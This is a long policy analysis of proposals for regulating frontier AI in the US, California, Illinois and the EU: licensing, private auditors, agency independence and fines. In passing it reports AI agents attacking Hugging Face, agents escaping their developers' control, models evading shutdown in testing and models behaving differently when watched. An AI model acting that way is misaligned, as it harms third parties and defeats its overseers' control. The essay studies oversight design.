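Nobody can count catastrophes the way a tester counts lifts, so a regulator of advanced AI would have to rely on indirect standards, for example that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that it has never evaded a shutdown command in testing. Congress would also have to be more specific than it once was, because since 2024 judges have had to decide for themselves what an unclear law means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress told an agency only to secure benevolent use, companies would challenge each major rule in court, and judges would decide what counts as benevolent.

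### Giving the job to existing departments

Congress could also give these powers to existing departments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department.

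The bill adds duties as companies get bigger. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has begun to. It would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish and follow a safety plan, register with the Under Secretary and undergo an annual audit.
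- A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also need continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to check developers.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then challenge it in federal court. The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That seems to conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give Homeland Security a similar power. It might also prevent officials from using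 export law as a makeshift restriction, as they did against Anthropic's models in June.

Using an existing department does not guarantee a quick start. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for establishing the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, then giving that office 180 days to write the main regulations. The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest like the one that led to the abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission, because much of its work is promoting American business.

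In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that developers would owe a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test developers' products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". A duty of care can adapt to new dangers, but companies cannot be sure what it requires until courts or officials have applied it.

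Senator Mark Kelly would have technical agencies define the dangers first. Under his proposal, as *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) explains, the government's standards institute, its national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish AI hazard levels. These would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require particular safeguards. Biology laboratories already work this way. Staff can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench at biosafety level 1, but they need sealed rooms and protective suits to handle Ebola at level 4. An AI model that could only explain published chemistry might need little more than an incident log, while one that could plan an attack on a power grid might have to stay in a sealed test environment.

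Hazard levels would let officials regulate a model by what it can do rather than how much its developer spent on it. But a pathogen's danger changes slowly, whereas a model may gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools. The agencies would have to reclassify models often, and developers would have a reason to test their models in ways that produced low levels.

### What happens to state law

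The federal bills differ most over whether states could keep their own rules. Companies prefer a single national standard, and Representative Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Supporters of state laws fear that Congress will replace existing protections with weaker ones.

| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bars states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
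| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is rewriting it | Displaces only state laws that are less strict |
| Senate draft | Stops states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks |
| Kelly's hazard levels | No displacement in Kornbluh's account |

The July text targets laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. It would preserve state rules on how people use AI, so California's law on dismissals by software would probably survive. A broader June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, including a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

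Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead with the stricter version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it this session. Its sponsors could reduce the risk of a regulatory gap by letting state laws apply until the federal rules take effect. Otherwise, delays or understaffing in the Under Secretary's office could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

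### Is AI too varied for one agency?

A program that assesses loans, a surgical robot and a chatbot have little in common. Existing regulators already know the industries that use them; a banking supervisor, for example, inspects banks and understands lending. An AI agency would have to learn lending, surgery and aviation, or write rules too general to suit any of them.

Calo replied that robots raise similar problems wherever people use them. They can physically hurt people, they behave in useful ways that nobody predicted, and people respond to them as if they were social beings. An agency that sees only one kind of robot may miss these similarities. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, treated drones as a safety matter and began to consider privacy only after heavy outside pressure. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years studying radios that choose their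 own frequencies without settling how to allow them.

The novelist Cory Doctorow objected that any legal principle that applied to robots would also be useful for computers. Calo answered that the law already treats physical injury differently. If a word processor destroys an important document, the document's owner generally cannot sue the software's maker, but the rule that protects the maker does not apply when a software fault injures somebody. He added that the government would need experts in complex software even if Doctorow was right.

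This is a good argument for shared expertise, but it does not show that one agency should make all the rules. A central body could test models and advise the banking supervisor, which would still decide whether a bank may use a particular program. The case for a single regulator is stronger for general-purpose models. The same model may write loan refusals, help a surgeon and search for flaws in software, so no industry's regulator is responsible for the model itself. Khanna's bill and the FRONTIER Act both apply mainly to such models.

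### Would licensing stifle the technology?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the usual model for a strict AI regulator. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect for Kansas, has proposed an AI agency modeled on it, according to Kornbluh. The NRC is also the usual example of the risks of strict regulation. In 2012 it approved the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, its first construction approval since 1978. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost.

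Licensing was only part of the reason. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, natural gas became cheap, and Vogtle's builders had serious construction problems after getting their licence. Still, licensing officials have a reason to be too cautious. The public will blame them for an accident at a plant they approved, but seldom notices the benefits lost when they delay a plant. Congress recognised this in 2024, when it told the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

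AI differs from nuclear power in ways that support both sides of the argument. A developer may release several models in a year, so a two-year review would outlast the product. Small companies could not afford one, which would protect the largest developers from competition. On the other hand, a regulator can order an unsafe reactor to close but cannot withdraw model weights once they are published, so refusing permission beforehand may be the only control that works.

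Congress could keep most of this benefit with fewer drawbacks by licensing only the most dangerous systems. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would exempt almost every start-up from its heavier duties, although spending is a crude measure of danger, especially as computing gets cheaper. Congress could also set a deadline for each decision, but it would then have to choose what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Automatic approval would reward a company for submitting an application too complicated to review in time, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed agency block every application. Refusal seems the better default for the most dangerous models, provided the company can ask a court to order a decision.

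### Staff and money

An agency can use its powers only if it has people who understand the systems. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison is rough, since the FDA oversees thousands of medicines and their factories, while the centre tests a small number of models by agreement with their developers. But $10 million would not pay for Khanna's plan, because ten auditors at each of the four companies he names, at $300,000 a year per auditor, would alone cost $12 million.

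The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre until 2029, according to FedScoop. Authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have had to approve the money each year.

Calo's hope that decent pay and the glamour of robotics would attract talented engineers was more plausible in 2014. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic's stock market flotation left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each, enough to fund the testing centre for a decade. A regulator could still recruit people who care more about safety than money and borrow staff from the national laboratories.

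Fees would help with the rest. Companies already pay for most of the FDA's work on human drugs and most of the NRC's budget, and Sunstein suggests that AI companies might fund his commission. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's top threshold would spend $10 billion on AI development in three years. A 0.5% levy on that spending would raise $50 million, or nearly $17 million a year, more than the testing centre's whole budget. Congress should set the levy by law, because an agency that had to negotiate its income with the companies would be more likely to end up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain, a problem known as regulatory capture.

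### Can a regulator be independent of the president?

For most of the last century, Congress could partly shield a regulator from the president. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that a president could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy, because Congress had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave similar protection to members of many other commissions.

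In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the same commission, without claiming any of those grounds. The Supreme Court heard her case that December. According to Kornbluh, it has since let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Sunstein notes an exception for the Federal Reserve (the central bank) and possibly a few other agencies. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could now create an independent AI commission.

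The case against protecting commissioners from dismissal is that it weakens democratic control. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and voters cannot remove a commissioner who uses that power badly. This version of the argument from mandate has some force for a body that could halt a major industry. But a president who can dismiss commissioners can also tell them which companies to favour. After the government's dispute with Anthropic, developers have reason to worry about a licence that depends on the president's goodwill.

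The ruling also weakens the case for creating a new commission instead of using an existing department, since the president could dismiss the people in charge of either. But the members of a five-member commission could still publish dissents, and a president who wanted a different decision might have to publicly dismiss three of them rather than privately instruct one department head.

Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it might hurt the president politically. Separate funding can protect a regulator from a hostile Congress but does little against a hostile president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than the annual budget. In February 2025 its acting head, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request the next payment.

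Duties written into the law are harder to evade. Kornbluh recommends firm deadlines, and default rules that take effect if the agency misses them, as Congress set for hazardous waste. Suppose the law forbade the release of any model above a certain hazard level until the agency had published its safety standards. A president who dismissed the commissioners to prevent strict standards would leave the ban in place. He could still appoint commissioners who would write weak standards, so Congress would also have to specify the minimum that the standards must contain.

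A law could let others enforce the rules if the agency refused. Kornbluh would let citizens sue, as American environmental laws do, and let state attorneys general enforce federal requirements. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives state attorneys general a more limited role. Those who opt in could seek fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of its reporting and audit rules. A president cannot dismiss state attorneys general, but he can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, the only official who could order a halt to a dangerous model.

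## Could industry bodies and private auditors do the work?

A new AI agency might struggle to hire experts or to resist a president's wishes. AI companies and private auditors already employ people who can test advanced models, so several proposals would give them part of a regulator's work. Under voluntary pledges, companies promise to supervise themselves. Under an industry-funded watchdog, they pay for a shared body that a public agency supervises. Under licensed private verification, they hire outside firms that the state has approved.

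| | Voluntary pledges | Industry-funded watchdog | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The companies | The watchdog, supervised by a public agency | The government |
| Who checks | Company staff and outside auditors the company picks | The watchdog's experts | Private firms with a state licence |
| Who pays | Each company | The industry as a whole | Usually the company under review |
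| Who can punish | No public body, unless another law applies | The watchdog and the agency above it | The government |

### What six companies promised the White House

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers:

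- The company monitors its models in training and in use, especially for dangerous abilities and for breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

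An internal team that had a duty to follow up problems and reported to a board committee might have helped OpenAI connect the warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

But under the accord, the companies are to agree on standards among themselves at regular meetings. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor or ignore a strict one, and no regulator could fine it for breaking the accord.

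At least one signatory, Anthropic, wants more than this. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how the company's position changed. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted to try prototypes first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. He compared this with how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

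### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its models and staff. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that both men want every frontier company to have them.

An outside evaluator who tests a finished model for a week sees only what the company is about to sell. An evaluator embedded in the company could also examine models it has not released, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

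The weakness of private auditing is that auditors depend on the laboratories for access. Rif Saurous, an auditor from METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Even an auditor that charges nothing faces this pressure, because a company that dislikes its findings can refuse to work with it again.

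A law could give evaluators a right to the access they now get by invitation. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 would require developers to show an evaluator their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review and would generally be free to criticise the company's conduct, as long as it didn't disclose confidential information. Under such a law, a developer could no longer end the scrutiny by ending its relationship with an evaluator, though it might still choose the evaluator.

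### A watchdog like the one for stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American brokerage firms. Almost every firm that deals with the public must join and pay fees. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

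In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet the safety of AI models, as Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the body would report to the SEC. The plan was partly a response to complaints from AI companies about improvised government action, such as the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Trump had not reviewed it, and it was unclear what the body would test, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The accord he signed in September did not create such a body.

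Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more definite proposal the same week. The federal government would oversee a standards body with a board of independent technical experts to review models. The industry would pay for the body's staff and computing power. The body would work with government agencies and the national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

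Industry money could pay the salaries that a public agency can't, and membership could be compulsory. FINRA can risk offending any one of its more than 3,000 member firms, but a watchdog for frontier AI might have only half a dozen large members. If they paid equal shares, each would provide about a sixth of the watchdog's budget, and any of them could seriously damage it by withholding staff or information.

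In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their nuclear plants. Every utility had reason to care about its competitors' safety, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Even so, the institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put pressure on the owner's board, and top executives left. Its criticism seems to have carried much more weight once a public regulator had shut the plant.

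### Regulatory markets

The theory behind licensed private verifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and cannot update them fast enough. Companies have the knowledge, but the public never gave them authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Hadfield and Clark would divide the work:

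1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. It requires every company in the market to buy oversight from one of them.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks their results and takes away the licences of those that fail.

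Suppose the law allows care robots that lift patients to cause one serious injury per 100,000 lifts. One private regulator might require extra sensors. Another might let makers use cheaper hardware if it could monitor every robot's data and halt any robot whose performance began to decline. The legislature would not need to know which method was better. If robots under the second regulator made 10 million lifts in a year, the law would allow 100 serious injuries. If they caused 300, the government would know that the method had failed.

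The danger is that regulators will compete by being lenient. Suppose a new AI model would earn its developer $50 million a week. A lenient regulator charges $6 million and finishes in two weeks, while a thorough one charges $3 million and takes six. The thorough one saves the developer $3 million in fees but costs it $200 million in delayed sales, so even waiving its fee would not make it attractive.

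Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would lose its licence and with it all its customers. That works for lifting robots, because injuries happen often enough to show which regulators are lenient, but it works badly for catastrophes. A lenient regulator and a strict one could both have perfect records for years, until one of the lenient regulator's clients caused a disaster. To tell them apart earlier, the government would have to repeat some of their tests, so it would still need experts of its own.

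### What California has enacted

California enacted two laws on private verification on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for this status, what qualifies them and when they should lose it. The criteria must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review.

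The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) expressly avoids making an audit a condition of developing or using an AI system. A developer that hires a verifier can pay it directly at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. California has therefore adopted only part of Hadfield and Clark's plan. It will judge the verifiers, but SB 813 sets no outcomes for AI models and does not require anyone to buy verification.

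Earlier versions offered developers a strong reason to take part. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The next reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This avoids the problem with Scherer's certificates, which would have left some injured people with nothing, but it also gives developers less to gain from an audit.

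The June 2026 version of the bill would also have created a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The enacted law has no commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

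The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether an AI system has the internal controls that state law requires. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without joining a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor:

- may not audit its own work, or a company in which it has an interest that could impair its independence;
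- may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months;
- must report what it could not examine, as well as what it found;
- must keep its evidence for at least 10 years;
- may not punish employees who report its misconduct.

The agency can strike off an auditor that breaks these rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer it to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting, and their own board investigates complaints about them.

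Two gaps in the law could matter. An auditor may not discuss a job with the company during the audit, but can accept one the day after finishing. An earlier version would have imposed a 12-month wait. The law also requires the auditor to give its report to the company, not the state, so a developer could keep a damning report private unless another law required disclosure.

### What California's experts recommended

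Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and asked four outside experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger ones. The resulting report came out on 18 November 2026. Its recommendations are not law, and the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December, would have to turn them into bills.

California would set baseline standards, rather than leaving them to each company, and would require verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. Verifiers would send the state their findings unredacted. A developer would have to prove that it complied, and Wiblin explains that if it could not, a court could make proof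 of compliance a condition of further development.

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. They would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody. The shorter deadline could have led OpenAI to report its 27 June alert 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but only if the company had recognised the alert's importance. The risk that a company may not recognise an important alert is another reason to have a verifier on the premises.

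California could also order a developer to shut down a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. These limits address part of the worry about the AI Kill Switch Act, whose draft requires orders to be proportionate but does not require them to end automatically.

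The most unusual proposal deals with recursive self-improvement. Each quarter, developers would report how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If the risk became unacceptable, the state could cap that share. Wiblin, who supports the plan, warns that companies could evade a cap by relabelling their research, for instance by classing an agent's repairs to training code as ordinary maintenance. A company could also expand its automated research under the cap by buying more chips. With a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for automated research, but if it bought another 100,000 it could use 40,000. A limit on the total amount of computing would avoid this.

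| | California law | California report | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a verifier? | No | Yes, if they are large | Yes, every year, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Who picks the verifier? | The developer | The state should consider doing so | The developer |
| What does the verifier check? | AI risks, or controls that state law requires | Compliance with state standards | Compliance with the act, including the developer's own safety plan |
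| Who receives the full findings? | The developer | The state | The developer, and state officials who want access |

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to act on incident reports and shutdown authority. He also welcomed standards and verification but, as Wiblin points out, did not mention the cap. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could bring it into force sooner with a two-thirds vote or in a special session.

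Illinois has gone further than California on compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its bill, SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026. By July, Governor JB Pritzker had indicated he would sign it. The bill would entitle auditors to all the materials they reasonably need and require developers to publish summaries of the findings. But auditors would mainly check whether a developer has kept promises it wrote itself, so a company that promises little could pass easily. California's report would avoid this problem by having the state write the minimum standards.

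### When the factory pays the inspector

Under both states' laws, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Gujarat had long required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor they hired themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

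They studied 473 factories over two years and randomly chose about half for the new arrangement. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- Chance, not the factory, determined which auditor each factory got.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to measure a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

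Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal maximum.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements in the same year reported more honestly when the factory was not their customer. This suggests that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the false reports. The factories also reduced their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment as policy.

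Licensing alone does not solve the problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators officially recognised the agencies that rated mortgage securities, but the banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

### Would the Gujarat method work for AI?

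AI developers could pay into a common pool, and a public body could assign the auditors. If five developers each contributed $10 million a year, the body could spend $45 million on audits and $5 million on repeating a sample of the tests. In its June proposal, Anthropic suggested pooled or government funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. California's report only recommends that the state consider assigning auditors. In November 2026, as Lau and colleagues note, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a federal bill that would have the government assign the testers.

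The trial supports these ideas, but it doesn't show that assigning auditors would be enough on its own. The researchers made several changes at once, so nobody can be sure how much each contributed. A legislature that assigned auditors but left out the repeat measurements might get much less honest audits than Gujarat did.

Repeating a measurement is also harder with AI. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent teams can test the same model for hacking ability and get different results because one gave it better tools or more time. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A disagreement between auditor and checker would therefore prove little unless the state had set out the test in detail and the auditor had kept full records.

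Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but the business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Wiblin, who disagrees with those groups about regulation, also says there are too few to audit every laboratory in depth. If only three firms were competent, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the one it preferred. A firm might also need months to learn how a laboratory worked, so it would be much less useful if the state reassigned it every year. A term of perhaps three years, which the developer could not shorten or extend, would be a reasonable compromise.

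A central pool also removes only one kind of temptation. An AI auditor may still hope to work for the developer one day, at several times the salary. Making auditors wait longer before taking such a job would help, though it might discourage good people from becoming auditors.

Finally, factory owners in Gujarat had reason to fear an honest audit, because the regulator could fine or close their factories. California's report proposes a similar threat through a shutdown power and compulsory standards. Under California's current laws, an honest audit would go to the developer, which could decide what to do about it.

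### Who captures whom?

Assignment by the state assumes that the state is impartial. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it mostly works for their benefit, because the people who gain each have more at stake than the people who lose. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $500 million a year and save the public the same amount. Each company would have $100 million a year at stake, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying, while each of some 340 million Americans would have less than $1.50 a year at stake.

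Capture can also produce strict rules because, as Stigler pointed out, established firms often want regulation that keeps out competitors. A compulsory audit costing $5 million would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it brought in $5 billion, but half if it brought in $10 million. So when Altman, Musk and Nadella praise a plan for an industry-funded watchdog, they may sincerely want predictable rules and also benefit if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million.

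The usual reply is that regulators have no choice but to rely on the developers, because only the developers understand their systems. There is much truth in this. Even METR's specialists relied on one of OpenAI's models to analyse the Hugging Face attack. A standard written without the industry's engineers might test for the wrong things.

But a developer can share what it knows without choosing who judges it. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, shows what can go wrong when these roles are combined. It lacked enough specialists, so it let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. They had the necessary expertise, but their employer needed the aircraft approved. A congressional investigation later published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

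California could apply this lesson to the working groups under SB 813. Engineers from AI companies could explain which tests are feasible and point out mistakes in a draft, while officials with no financial interest would make the final choice and publish their reasons. The state would still need a few experts who could tell when the engineers' advice was self-serving. Private verifiers can reduce the number of specialists a government has to employ, but a government with none could not check the verifiers' work itself.

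## What would make companies obey the rules?

Even an honest audit changes little if the company can safely ignore it. To make companies comply, a government needs a rule precise enough that a breach is clear, records that would show a breach, someone who checks them, and a penalty that outweighs what the company gained by breaking the rule.

A law could require developers to report within 48 hours whenever one of their AI agents enters another company's computers without permission. It would be much easier to tell whether a developer broke that rule than whether it "developed AI responsibly". But for the rule to work, the developer would have to keep logs that its agents can't alter, and an inspector would have to compare them with the reports. The developer would also have to expect to lose more by hiding an intrusion than by reporting it.

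### When breaking a rule pays

Economists since Gary Becker, who published the idea in 1968, have expressed deterrence as a simple condition. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the company gains from the breach. A company that cares only about money will obey if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a developer could release a model six weeks early by skipping a compulsory safety test, and the model earns $50 million a week. The developer would gain $300 million. If the authorities catch a quarter of such breaches, the fine has to exceed $1.2 billion to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. If they catch nine in ten, a fine of about $333 million is enough.

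Companies also fear bad publicity, and many obey the law simply because it is the law. Some breaches are accidents, and a developer that doesn't know its agents have escaped isn't deciding whether to comply. But the threat of a fine can still give it a reason to pay for better monitoring beforehand.

### Fines compared with Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's finances have become visible because it plans to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. American rules require audited annual accounts in a share-offering document, so auditors should have checked the 2025 figure, but companies can usually publish interim figures, such as those for 2026, without an audit. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives third-quarter 2026 revenue as $16.96 billion, or about $184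 million a day.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $2 million a day | About 1% of daily revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | About 11% of daily revenue |
| EU cap of 3%, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | About 18 hours of revenue |
| EU cap of 3%, based on 2026 revenue | About $1.5 billion, if the fourth quarter matches the third | About 8 days of revenue |

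In 2025, the $20 million penalty would have exceeded Anthropic's average daily revenue of $12.6 million. A penalty fixed by statute can become too small within a year when a company grows this fast.

A company gains less from defying a shutdown order than its revenue suggests, because switching off models also saves money. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Even if a shutdown saved all of that, the company would still be worse off by about 43% of its revenue, or $80 million a day at the third quarter's rate. It would lose less by paying a fine of $20 million a day and keeping every model running. An order would more likely cover one model, though, and many customers would switch to another of the company's models. The fine would then exceed the gain from defiance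 if less than a quarter of that $80 million was at stake. Defiance should be easy to detect, since the government can check whether the model is still running.

The EU's cap on fines depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year". If that means the year before the decision, as in EU competition law, a fine on Anthropic in December 2026 could not exceed $138 million. A fine of that size would not deter the developer in the six-week example, even if it were certain to be caught. Delaying the decision until January would raise the cap to about $1.5 billion, which would deter the same breach if the chance of punishment was above one in five.

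The Commission may also fine a company far less than the law allows. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaking the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Google's parent company had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so the fines were about a quarter of 1% of revenue, while the law allows up to 10%.

### What the European Commission can do

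Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. All these providers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

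The Office can demand information and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model itself. It can require the provider to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives misleading information, refuses to take a corrective measure or denies the Commission access to a model. The cap is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first let the provider respond to its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

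Taking a model off the market could cost a company more than a fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing that market would cost about $37 million a day. Within four days, the lost sales would exceed the largest fine available in 2026.

The maximum fines do not closely match the danger. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. A provider that fails to keep an advanced model under control faces a maximum fine of less than half that percentage.

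### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

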